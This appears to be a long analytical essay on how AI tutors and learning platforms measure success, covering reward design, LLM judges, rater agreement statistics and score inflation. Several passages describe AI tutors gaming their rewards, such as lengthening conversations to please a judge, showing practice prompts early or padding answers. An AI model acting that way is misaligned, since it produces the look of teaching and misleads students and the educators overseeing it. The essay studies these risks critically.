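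RM Compare sells comparative judgement as an alternative to exam scores, classroom observations and attendance, which it dismisses as "blunt tools". That description makes its own product look more necessary. Even a narrow exam can be a valuable check on a chatbot's assessment of its own teaching.

OpenAI's position is closer to RM Compare's than the criticism suggests. The company says education systems should define success in their own context and evaluate AI against their own standards. It also writes that "there will be no silver bullet in terms of what to optimize for", and that educators must be able to guide the trade-offs.

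An education ministry might give persistence more weight than recall in OpenAI's suite, but this would have limited effect if OpenAI alone decided which behaviour in a conversation counts as persistence. To set its own standard, the ministry would need to be able to inspect and replace the graders, or to judge the product mainly by tests it controls. OpenAI plans to release the suite publicly, which would make inspection easier if the release includes the graders' criteria.

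### Rewards for language-model tutors

CK-12's algorithm can only choose from help that people have already written, but a language-model tutor can write almost anything, so its reward must cover a much wider range of behaviour. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of such tutors, 15 of which optimised the tutor's teaching. Across all 88, ten measured what human students learned, and only one tested transfer or memory after a delay. Many of the others never set out to measure human learning. The review describes a trade-off similar to CK-12's. Scoring every reply gives a tutor plenty to learn from, but the scores are easy to game, while delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely but are noisy.

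Companies often care about engagement, partly because students who leave a product cannot learn from it. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) worked with the Dutch company Futurewhiz on a program that chooses one of 20 sets of teaching instructions for an AI tutor, depending on the subject and topic. They trained the program with an AI judge that checked each conversation for 14 features, such as whether the tutor gave suitable support and whether the student seemed to understand. They then measured how many students went on to a practice exercise.

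In 656 conversations with 359 high-school students, the program's preferred instructions led to practice 19.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the company's standard instructions. When the program sometimes tried other instructions, the rate was 28.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The judge scored conversations that led to practice slightly higher (0.599 compared with 0.560). Too few students did the exercises for Chang and colleagues to tell whether higher-scoring conversations led to more correct answers.

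It makes sense to encourage students to move on to practice, but making this the only target would be risky. Futurewhiz's standard instructions tell the tutor to bring up a practice button once the student shows enough understanding. A tutor rewarded for the number of students who start practising could show the button earlier. In longer conversations, the program also needed about three fewer turns, which the researchers call greater efficiency. That may be right, but the AI tutor on NUMI slowed students down and, with a mastery rule, helped them learn slightly more.

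The Dutch trial also illustrates a problem with training on simulated students. In simulation, the program came to favour asking students to teach the topic back to the tutor, but it switched to warm, step-by-step coaching with real students. If the researchers had stopped after the simulation, they would have deployed a teaching style that suited simulated students better than real ones.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on real people's records to make them more realistic. Their chess simulators predicted a particular player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when prompted to imitate the same player. The team then used a simulator of players in general to train a chess tutor. The tutor saw a player's bad move and wrote advice, the simulator chose a new move, and a chess engine calculated how much better the new move was.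 That improvement was the main part of the tutor's reward. Two other scores reduced the reward if the tutor misdescribed the board or departed from the intended teaching style.

Competitive players later rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it. They found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of the responses, up from 75.7% before this training. Ratings for guidance rose from 2.99 to 3.31 out of 5, and for personalisation from 2.80 to 3.93. A tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player scored lower on all three measures, but its reward also left out the scores for accuracy and style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a more realistic player.

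The simulator may also be too easy to teach. After reading advice, it switched to the correct move 91% of the time, which the researchers count as a strength. But for chess they had no records of how players had reacted to advice. A language model wrote the advice in the training data, and a chess engine supplied the move the simulated player was supposed to make next. A real beginner might misunderstand the same advice or ignore it. The reward also depends only on a second try in the same position, like second-try success on a maths platform, and does not measure whether a player would avoid a similar mistake in the next game. The tutor that Macina and colleagues trained at least had to prepare its simulated student for a new problem.

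### Scoring the conversation instead of the student

*PEARL* bases most of the tutor's reward on the quality of its teaching. An AI judge scores each conversation with a simulated student on eight qualities: accuracy, not revealing the answer, completeness, a manageable mental load, Socratic questioning, encouraging students to reflect, adapting to the student, and emotional support. If the tutor does not complete its task, it earns nothing for any of them. By default, all eight count equally, so the tutor can gain as much from improving its emotional support as its accuracy. This equal weighting is a value judgement that a school might well disagree with.

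Training against the judge at first lengthened the average conversation from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. More rounds probably gave the tutor more chances to display the behaviour the judge rewarded. The researchers then added a length penalty, which brought the final average back to 6.9 rounds. The overall score rose slightly, but the scores for Socratic questioning and adapting to the student fell. The judge did not penalise long conversations, so people had to notice the problem and decide how much weight to give a student's time.

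Teachers who compared whole conversations preferred the trained tutor to the original model about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. But they preferred two leading commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, to the trained tutor. The judge's choices matched teachers' in 82% of 300 comparisons, which supports using it in place of teachers' opinions. No real students took part, so nobody knows whether the conversations teachers preferred would have taught students more.

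### A tutor checked against an unaided exam

The best evidence of learning from an optimised tutor comes from a Python course in ten Taipei high schools. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave all students the same lessons and AI chatbot. They randomly assigned half the students to practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

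The algorithm estimated each student's starting point, learning speed and highest achievable level. It used a language model to count serious attempts at each problem and to judge how productively the student had used the chatbot. Before each problem, it simulated many possible sequences and chose the one it expected to lead to the highest performance. Its target was therefore predicted mastery. The exam scores came too late to guide its choices, so the exam was a held-out measure.

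After five months, students took a paper exam in person without digital devices, and outside graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues cite estimates that such a gain equals six to nine months of schooling, but those estimates come from broad comparisons of school systems and may not apply to a first programming course.

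The gain went mainly to beginners, who improved by 0.215 standard deviations, while students with prior Python skills gained almost nothing. Students given the adaptive sequence solved about as many problems as those without it, but spent more time on them. A statistical analysis linked nearly all the benefit to this extra effort, although the researchers warn that the link may not be causal. Harder or better-matched problems seem to have kept students working, so time on the platform rose along with learning. A platform that maximised time directly could increase it through slow pages and unclear questions, without improving learning.

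| Reward or measure of success | What it sees | What it misses | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (Chang and colleagues) | Whether a student goes on to practise | Whether the student learned | University researchers and a tutoring company |
| Simulated student (Yang and colleagues) | Whether a simulated player finds a better move | How real players respond, and later games | Microsoft and university researchers |
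| Rubric scores (*PEARL*) | Eight qualities of a conversation | What a real student takes from it | University and company researchers, using learning-science rubrics |
| Predicted mastery, checked by an exam (Chung and colleagues) | Attempts, code edits and chats, then unaided exam answers | Memory after the course | University researchers |

In all four projects, the teams that built the tutors also chose how to measure success. Educators and expert players mostly contributed later, by checking instructions or rating what the tutors wrote. The Taipei project still got a good result, although its researchers came from business, computing and information management. They used ideas from education research, such as matching problems to a student's current level, and tested the outcome with an exam the algorithm could not influence.

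The Taipei algorithm also had few ways to exploit flaws in its reward. It could only choose among four difficulty levels, and every student had to complete at least two problems at each of the three harder levels in every module. It could not rewrite the problems, give away answers or change how the chatbot responded. CK-12's algorithm could only select material that experts had written, so a flawed reward could at worst make it choose a poor hint. Schmucker and colleagues now expect generative AI to write new help automatically. That could replace the many hints that do no good, but it would also remove this protection.

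## Can an AI judge stand in for the experts?

The case for putting experts in charge assumes that no cheaper substitute can do their work. The most serious candidate is an LLM judge. A capable model can draft a marking scheme in a minute and apply it thousands of times a night. MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use, ran 2.5 million such evaluations in six months, or about 14,000 a day. At one minute each, a day's evaluations would take a person nearly 230 hours. An optimisation loop needs scores at this speed, which no panel of teachers can match.

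Experts are an imperfect standard. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) report in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* that four physics instructors gave the same exam answer 7, 5, 6 and 1 out of 18, even though they used a marking scheme they had written together. If an AI judge agrees with experts as closely as they agree with each other, a platform seems to gain little by paying for more expert marking.

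### How an LLM judge works

The judge is an ordinary language model. Its instructions contain the task, the marking criteria (the rubric) and the student's answer, and it returns a verdict, usually with a short reason. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe software that sends each criterion to the model separately, because a model that marks several qualities at once tends to confuse them. Criteria can have different weights, and a negative weight penalises a fault. With yes-or-no criteria, the score is:

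score = total weight of the criteria that apply / total of the positive weights

The software keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a pupil explains why 0.8 is larger than 0.65. The rubric gives 1 point for the right conclusion and 2 for comparing tenths, and takes off 1 for any false statement. An explanation that earns all 3 points but contains a false statement scores (1 + 2 − 1)/3, or 0.67.

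The software can also take a vote among several models, or let a model reply that it cannot assess an answer. These features address known weaknesses of AI judges, which can favour an option because of its position in a list or give different verdicts on the same work.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge running on Gemini 3 Flash on 819 yes-or-no decisions about university chemistry answers. It matched the human graders 78.0% of the time, or 80.7% when its instructions included five marked examples. In earlier research, a much smaller model trained on the human marks reached 86.8%, so collecting expert marks may still be worth the effort.

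### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two raters give almost everyone a 3, they will often agree by chance. Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce, and counts large gaps more heavily than small ones. The version most common in essay scoring squares the gaps:

κ = 1 − [sum of (i − j)² × O] / [sum of (i − j)² × E]

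O is the number of answers that received mark i from the person and j from the judge. E is the number one would expect if the judge had given out the same marks at random. Here is an invented example with 100 answers and marks from 1 to 3:

| | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Person gives 2 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Person gives 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
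| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 answers and differ by one mark on the other 30, so the observed disagreement is 30 × 1² = 30. Multiplying each row total by each column total and dividing by 100 gives the counts expected by chance. In those counts, 50 answers differ by one mark and 15 by two, so the expected disagreement is 50 × 1² + 15 × 2² = 110. Kappa is therefore 1 − 30/110, or 0.73. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

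By a common convention, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "good", but a judge can reach that range without ever giving the same mark as a person. Suppose a person gives equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s on a five-point scale, and the judge always gives one mark more. Kappa is then 0.71 and the correlation is a perfect 1. The extra mark would do no harm if a platform only compared two versions of a lesson, but it would matter a great deal if the platform used the marks to decide who moves on.

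Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. Most used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old, and only seven covered essays written to show knowledge of a subject. A platform therefore has to check the judge on its own students' work rather than rely on another study's figure.

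### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool uses 21 judges to monitor its products, each checking for one kind of failure, such as a factual error, excessive praise or a shallow explanation. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts reviewing them. The 2.5 million evaluations flagged 140,000 failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. In one incident, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a vendor had upgraded the model behind the judge. An optimisation loop comparing that day's scores with the previous day's would have attributed the drop to whichever edit it was testing.

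The team made three changes. For most failures, a judge now had to fail a response on several separate runs, up to five, before an analyst saw it. The team also chose the best model for each judge and rewrote most of the rubrics to count only clear and serious failures. The old rubric for excessive praise, for example, could fail a response for containing three complimentary phrases. This caught warm but useful feedback, such as telling a student that their paragraph correctly identified both causes, then suggesting how to sharpen one. Under the new rubric, a response fails only if praise dominates it and crowds out the teaching.

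On 2,482 invented test cases, alarms fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. The share of alarms that were real rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team created as a check. However, the team had tuned the judges on these same test cases and designed the severe failures to be unmistakable. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the judges now miss.

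Of the 43 real failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off responses. Finding those is verification and takes no knowledge of teaching. The judge for shallow explanations failed 55% of the test responses before the changes and 0.12% afterwards. That makes it a better alarm, but it would be a poor success criterion, because an optimisation loop could make explanations gradually worse without the judge failing any of them.

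People with teaching experience also helped with the repair. A former classroom teacher led the development of the judges, and the analysts who reviewed some of the test cases included a current and a former educator.

### Partial credit in physics

Tang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the four instructors on 20 handwritten answers to a question about a stone thrown from a library roof. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. In the first round, which used ten answers and a rubric of broad skills, the correlation was 0.88 among the instructors and 0.89 when GPT-4o was added as a fifth rater.

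By this measure, GPT-4o was almost as good as a fifth instructor. Averaging over more raters normally increases reliability, and by the usual formula, a fifth instructor as consistent as the other four would have raised it to about 0.90. The instructors then rewrote the rubric as a detailed checklist and marked ten different answers. Their reliability was 0.94, and another instructor should have raised it to about 0.95, but adding GPT-4o lowered it to between 0.90 and 0.92.

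Nearly all the difficulty was with middling answers. In the first round, the instructors' figure for these was only 0.28, or 0.30 with GPT-4o included. There were only three such answers, and this statistic tends to be low when answers are similar in quality. With the checklist, the instructors' figure for middling answers was 0.89, and between 0.77 and 0.90 with GPT-4o included. The checklist probably helped, although the new answers may also have been easier to mark.

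Giving GPT-4o an example of a full-mark answer made it much worse at marking middling ones. Its agreement with the instructors on these answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one student 14.5 on average, on a scale where the best answers got 20, but GPT-4o gave the same student average marks of 3 to 6. In one setting, agreement was only 0.11 for middling answers but still 0.92 overall. Anyone who checked only the overall agreement would have approved a judge that could not mark students who half understood the topic, the ones a tutor most needs to diagnose.

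GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably read and mark these answers better. But the instructors disagreed about how many marks to give for partial understanding until they wrote more specific rules. A better model could apply such rules more accurately, but somebody still has to decide how much credit to give a correct method with a wrong answer.

### Automatically written rubrics

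Models may be able to write the rules too. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built a test from 615 questions about business-school cases. A language model wrote a checklist for each question, and a second model marked AI systems' answers against it. Three people with experience of grading business cases checked the results on ten questions. They wrote their own rubrics and marked the answers before they saw the models' versions.

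The graders rated all the automatic rubrics and 96% of the automatic scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of comparisons, they preferred the automatic score to their own or considered the two equivalent. The judge was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than the graders. Its score was within ten points of a grader's in 40% of cases, while two graders' scores were that close in 47%. On one answer, the graders' scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

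This is good evidence that a model can turn an expert's answer into a usable checklist, but much weaker evidence that it can decide what a good answer contains. Every checklist drew on a solution that experts had written for instructors, and Patel and colleagues discarded questions without one. Their rubrics also cover only the listed items, so a false statement elsewhere in an answer may not lower its score.

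The team tried two other judge models and got the same overall ranking of the three AI systems they compared. On individual questions, however, the judges ranked the systems identically only 35% of the time. A platform could reasonably use such a judge to compare two versions of a course over thousands of answers, but not to decide whether an individual student passes.

Where no expert solution exists, AI can still help people write criteria. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a draft rubric against a "rubric of rubrics" and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, an AI judge rated the tool's rubrics above those produced with simpler tools, and two human experts had broadly supported the judge's scores. The paper also cites research showing that evaluators add, split and revise criteria as they see more work. This is a problem for anyone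 who hopes to write a rubric once and leave a loop running against it, because the loop will keep producing work that nobody had seen when they wrote the criteria.

### Benchmarks where students always cooperate

A sound rubric can also leave out how students respond to the tutor. Many benchmarks for AI tutors reward scaffolding, such as guiding questions and small hints. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score more than 9,000 conversations on how much the tutor scaffolded and how far the student followed its lead, which they call uptake. Their uptake scale runs from −1, where the student sets the direction, to +1, where the student follows the tutor completely.

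| Conversations | Average scaffolding (1 to 5) | Average uptake (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Four tutoring benchmarks | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Three real chatbots designed to scaffold | 2.4 to 4.1 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Two real chatbots not designed to scaffold | 1.4 to 1.7 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The uptake figure of 0.68 comes from a Khan Academy collection that its creators had filtered to show effective use. Uptake averaged 0.30 and 0.36 with the other two scaffolding chatbots. In one conversation, the chatbot kept asking guiding questions until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

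Part of the gap may reflect who the students were. The benchmarks all involve school-level work, and several use simulated pupils, while most of the real chatbots served university students. Low uptake is also not always bad, because, as Neagu and colleagues point out, someone who has been stuck for hours may reasonably want a direct answer. Still, many real students don't answer a tutor's questions, and a tutor trained to score well on such a benchmark would learn to teach students who always do.

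The AI judge performed fairly well. It correctly distinguished good scaffolding from poor in 93.8% of a human-labelled sample, and two human raters accepted 78.9% of its uptake scores on average. The raters could see those scores, which may have made them more likely to agree. But the judge only measured uptake because the researchers had noticed that existing rubrics ignored the student.

### Essay scoring and shared mistakes

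High agreement with human raters shows that an AI judge is reliable in much the same way as another trained marker. This agreement is only partial evidence of validity, because people and software can reward the same irrelevant feature. The problem has existed in automated essay scoring for sixty years.

Project Essay Grade, introduced in 1966, used features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the scores human raters would give. Later systems, including e-rater and IntelliMetric, used many more features of language. They agreed with trained raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and they came into use on large tests such as the TOEFL, GRE and GMAT. Critics then showed that some systems gave higher scores for long answers or advanced vocabulary, regardless of content.

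A simple model shows how agreement can favour the wrong judge. Suppose human marks depend equally on an essay's quality, its length and random error, and that quality and length are unrelated. Judge A has the same weakness for length, while Judge B ignores it. If every component varies by the same amount, the correlations are:

| | With human marks | With true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: quality + length + error | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/√3 = 0.58 |
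| Judge B: quality + error | 1/√6 = 0.41 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |

Judge B is better at recognising quality, but a platform that chose the judge with the highest human agreement would pick Judge A. The problem is harder to spot in practice because length is partly relevant, as a longer essay may develop its argument further. An optimisation loop using Judge A would soon favour padding because it raises the score.

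Language models have not removed this risk. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their judge on 100 invented chatbot conversations, and it recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

Even so, the best current systems perform well. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that automated systems outperformed human raters on every metric in a study of French language certification. The systems maintained their performance on a second set of essays, on which the human raters did worse, and the researchers found no bias by gender or first language in the main set. They also checked whether the systems' scores were related to features of the language in the way human scores were, which is closer to a proper validity argument than measuring agreement alone.

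Results for general-purpose models are more mixed. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models without training them on marked essays. The best reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 when giving American school essays one overall mark. The best result for scoring separate qualities, such as organisation or grammar, was 0.41 on one collection of essays and 0.32 on another. A tutor needs those separate scores to decide what to teach next.

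### What platforms can delegate

Platforms can already delegate most routine marking to AI judges if experts have written specific criteria and the answers are not borderline. They can also have an AI draft rubrics from an expert's model answer, and use judges to flag responses that need human review. Experts would then mark only samples. Kucia and colleagues found that a very small set of human marks was often enough to detect a judge's harshness on grammar, so that a platform could correct for it. Detecting bias on content and organisation usually took much larger samples.

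Deciding what counts as good work is harder to hand over to an AI, because experts may disagree for legitimate reasons. *Judging the Judges* (2026) asked experts to review several models' evaluations of school science materials, and concluded that the disagreements reflected different views of knowledge more than simple model errors. Whoever picks one model as a platform's judge also adopts that model's view of knowledge, perhaps without noticing. Agreement between models and experts also varies with the quality being rated. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models' ratings of maths tutoring responses had a rank correlation of 0.79 with experienced tutors' ratings for how caring the responses were, but only 0.54 for how useful they were.

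People also still need to look at what a loop produces, as the educators did when they noticed that UNED's retrained tutor was monotonous. A second AI judge that does not see the criteria, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, would add a check with little extra effort, though it could miss some of the same problems as the first.

None of the studies of MagicSchool, the physics exam, the business cases or the tutoring conversations compared the judge's scores with what students could later do unaided, so they don't show whether those scores track learning. Adak and colleagues conclude from their review of AI tutors that high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show learning. Imitating experts more accurately would not show that a judge's scores track learning either, because the lesson plans that expert tutors preferred in StudentBench did not lead to reliably better results.

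## How far can experts be trusted to define success?

The argument for putting experts in charge assumes that they judge learning better than engineers would alone. Research on teachers and examiners gives some reason to doubt this.

### What maths teachers expect pupils to find hard

Many maths teachers expect students to find the equation x · 6 + 66 = 81.90 easier than the same problem in words. In one worded version, students work out the hourly wage of Ted, a waiter, who multiplies it by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90. The other version has no story: some number times 6, plus 66, is 81.90.

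Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked 67 teachers of Grades 7 to 12 and 35 mathematics education researchers to rank such problems by difficulty. The set also included arithmetic versions, in which the unknown is the result of a calculation, such as (81.90 − 66)/6 = x. They compared the rankings with the results of two groups of students at an urban high school who were finishing first-year algebra or had already completed it.

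| Share answering correctly | Story | Words without a story | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first group (76 students) | 73% | 67% | 53% |
| Algebra, first group | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Arithmetic, second group (171 students) | 80% | 74% | 56% |
| Algebra, second group | 60% | 48% | 29% |

Both groups did worst on the equations. Only 12% of the teachers and 23% of the researchers had consistently ranked equations as harder than problems in words.

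The students' written work helps explain why. Many solved the story problems by working backwards, subtracting the tips from the total and dividing by six. Working backwards or using trial and error succeeded about 70% of the time, while formal algebra succeeded about half the time. Students left 30% of the algebra equations blank.

The teachers were right about other things. For example, 84% knew that the arithmetic versions would be easier than the algebra. Nathan and Koedinger measured overall accuracy with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of problems:

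τ = (pairs ranked in the right order − pairs ranked in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The teachers scored 0.61, so they put roughly 80% of the pairs in the right order.

A related analysis of 105 teachers suggests that those who have studied more mathematics are more likely to make the mistake. In *Expert Blind Spot*, Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001) report that 30 middle-school teachers scored 0.73, while 39 high-school teachers, who had generally studied more mathematics, scored 0. The researchers' explanation is that people who know a subject well assume learners will also find its formal notation simplest. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* reports a similar pattern among 48 trainees, where those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think students must master equations before story problems.

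These figures are less precise than they look. Six types of problem give only 15 pairs, so a few swaps change tau a lot. The teachers also ranked problems for their own students, whereas the scores came from a single school. Middle-school and high-school teachers differ in how much maths they studied, but also in the age of their students.

Having subject experts work with people who understand teaching would help, but most of the mathematics education researchers misjudged the equations too. The teachers' rankings closely matched the order of topics in their districts' textbooks (τ = 0.87), so they may have absorbed the belief from those books. A committee of experts who learned from the same books could share the same mistake.

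Experts can define success without predicting what will help students achieve it. They can say what a student who has learned algebra should be able to do, and the platform can find out by experiment which hints and lessons get students there, as Schmucker and colleagues did at CK-12.

However, experts can build a mistaken prediction into their definition of success. For example, a platform might require students to master equations before it offers them story problems. Of the 76 students in the first group, 27 had skills that fitted only the opposite order, five had skills that fitted only this order, and most of the rest had skills that fitted both. The rule would therefore keep many students from problems they could already solve, though the platform's own data could reveal this.

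Data could not show whether a student who finds Ted's wage by working backwards has learned algebra. A maths teacher might say no, because the method fails once the unknown appears on both sides, as in 6x + 66 = 2x + 81.90. A teacher of practical numeracy might accept it. Deciding which answer suits the course takes knowledge of the subject and of what students will study next.

### Disagreement between markers

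Experts who avoid the blind spot may still disagree. The people who mark England's GCSEs and A levels have on average 10 years of examining experience and 20 of teaching, according to Ofqual, the exams regulator. Exam boards monitor them by secretly giving them answers that senior examiners have already marked, typically about one in every 20. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, used 16.4 million marks, nearly all from these checks, to estimate how often candidates would receive the grade implied by the senior examiners' marks.

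The chance of getting the senior examiners' grade ranged from 96% in one mathematics qualification to 52% in one combining English language and literature. Nearly half the candidates for the English qualification would get a different grade. But in every qualification, more than 95% of candidates would get the senior examiners' grade or the one next to it.

Some of these differences are mistakes, caused by lapses in concentration or failure to follow procedure. Others arise because markers can reasonably give the same answer different marks. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* reports that biology markers more often disagree about what a student's answer implies, while English language markers are more likely to disagree about what the question should assess. Closer supervision can reduce mistakes, but it cannot resolve disagreements about what a question should assess.

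Teachers can disagree even more about whether teaching is good. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers rated automatic comments on essays by learners of English. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Ratings of whether a comment was comprehensible had an alpha of −0.18 for comments aimed at elementary learners and 0.39 for those aimed at upper-intermediate learners. At advanced level, every teacher rated every comment comprehensible, but alpha was zero because the ratings did not vary. A low alpha can therefore exaggerate disagreement when nearly all the ratings are the same.

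Experts may also agree about a student's problem but not about what to do next. *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach* (2025) asked ten experts to rate a spelling tutor. All ten gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases when judging its reasoning about students' errors, but in only 26.7% when judging its teaching actions. The paper attributes the difference to there being several good ways to tutor. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of a hint that one teacher sees as effective scaffolding and another, with equally good reasons, sees as giving away the answer.

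An optimisation loop that averages ratings would hide disagreement between teachers. If half the teachers give a hint 5 out of 5 and half give it 1, it scores 3, the same as a hint that every teacher rates 3. A platform should therefore record how much ratings vary and have somebody decide what to do about divisive hints.

Training can reduce disagreement. In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), two graduate students in education discussed 20 sample answers from virtual teaching assistants before rating the full set. Their agreement (intraclass correlation) was 0.81 after 80 answers and 0.78 at the end. Subject training probably also helps. In *SafeTutors* (2026), agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.68 over three stages of checking AI tutors' behaviour, while the raters' training became less specialised. But the later tasks were also more subjective, so training may explain only part of the difference.

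Comparative judgement does not need a detailed marking scheme. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of judgements and found that about ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough. They recommend a minimum reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. When Ofqual compared this method with ordinary marking of long answers, the rank orders were very similar, so using it on a platform is unlikely to produce a very different ranking.

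Pursuing agreement for its own sake can make a measure worse. Rhead and colleagues warn that exam boards could improve their figures by checking examiners only on answers that are easy to mark. Raters will agree more about whether a tutor asked a question than about whether it was a good one. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue in *Beyond Agreement* that researchers should judge labels by their validity and their value for improving learning, not by agreement alone. If teachers dispute whether a hint gives too much away, the platform can check how well students who saw it do later on their own.

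Leaving the choice to engineers would not avoid these disagreements. An engineer who counts every hint before a correct answer as helpful has taken a side in the dispute about scaffolding, perhaps without knowing it exists.

### Campbell's law

Assessment specialists write most standardised tests, and schools have found ways to raise scores on those too. The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. This principle, now called Campbell's law, resembles Goodhart's law but puts more emphasis on damage to the activity. One of Campbell's examples was a programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to specific test questions.

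Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for similar effects in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district judged its schools by a commercial multiple-choice test and had switched from one such test to another after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

The tests reported scores as school grades and months, so 3.7 was the national average for third-graders in spring. In maths, the typical school scored 4.25 in the old test's last year and 3.7 when the new test arrived. By 1990 it had recovered to about 4.3 on the new test, but it scored 3.83 on the old one, which teachers no longer had a reason to prepare for. Anyone following the published results would have thought that the schools were back to their earlier standard.

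Individual results showed the same gap. About 750 students took both tests in 1990, and their median maths score was at the 67th percentile nationally on the district's test but the 51st on the old one.

To check whether students had tried less hard because the test did not count, the researchers gave another group a different version of the district's current test, also without consequences. Scores were within two percentile points of the official ones, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. They also wrote a test of the same content with other kinds of question, including open-ended ones, and adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts. Students scored 15 percentile points lower on it in maths and seven lower in reading.

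The inflation was not uniform, since students did about as well in reading on the old test as on the current one. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin and relies heavily on this one unnamed district and its unnamed tests. It considers deliberate cheating by educators a neglected explanation. The anonymity is a weakness because other researchers cannot check the district's results. But if teachers cheated because the scores mattered, that would also be an example of Campbell's law.

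Expert graders can give in to the same pressure. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) describes research on New York's high-school exit exams, where graders had raised the scores of 40% of the students who fell just short of passing. The graders may have meant to help those students, but they made the scores less accurate around the cutoff that decided who passed.

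The best reply is that the trouble comes mainly from how people use a measure. Specialists wrote the district's old test, and its questions were the same in 1986 and 1990, but the schools looked worse on it once their reputations no longer depended on the results. A test that makes a poor target can therefore still be a good check on another target.

In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) explains that matching a test to the curriculum does not prevent score inflation, because teachers can still concentrate on the parts the test includes. He recommends redesigning tests to make inflation harder, setting targets that schools can reach, using several measures and restoring a role for professional judgement.

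*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* describes one such redesign, which puts audit questions in the high-stakes test itself. If students do much better on the ordinary questions than on the audit questions, the scores are probably inflated. In the first three trials, all in mathematics, the audit questions often worked as expected. A learning platform could also use audit questions if it kept them out of the reward.

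### Algebra or persistence?

Even a perfect measure would not show how much the thing it measures is worth. Suppose version A of a course raises algebra scores by 0.10 standard deviations and has no effect on persistence. Version B raises algebra by 0.04 and persistence by 0.12. If algebra has a weight of w and persistence has the rest, then:

score of A = 0.10w

score of B = 0.04w + 0.12(1 − w)

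Version A wins if w, the weight on algebra, is more than two-thirds. A psychometrician can estimate the uncertainty in these gains, advise whether the persistence scale is good enough to use, and warn that a standard deviation of persistence may not be comparable to one of algebra. But none of this shows whether algebra deserves that much weight.

People have confused these questions before. In the 1950s, the American press complained that professional educators had controlled the school maths curriculum for too long. University mathematicians then helped create a new curriculum, the New Math, based on set theory and number theory. Nathan and colleagues blame its failure on the mathematicians' belief that students would understand maths once they saw its logical structure. Teachers could have tested that belief in a few classrooms. But the reformers also wanted school maths to rest on the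 same foundations as university maths, and no experiment could show whether that was a good aim for children who would never study maths at university.

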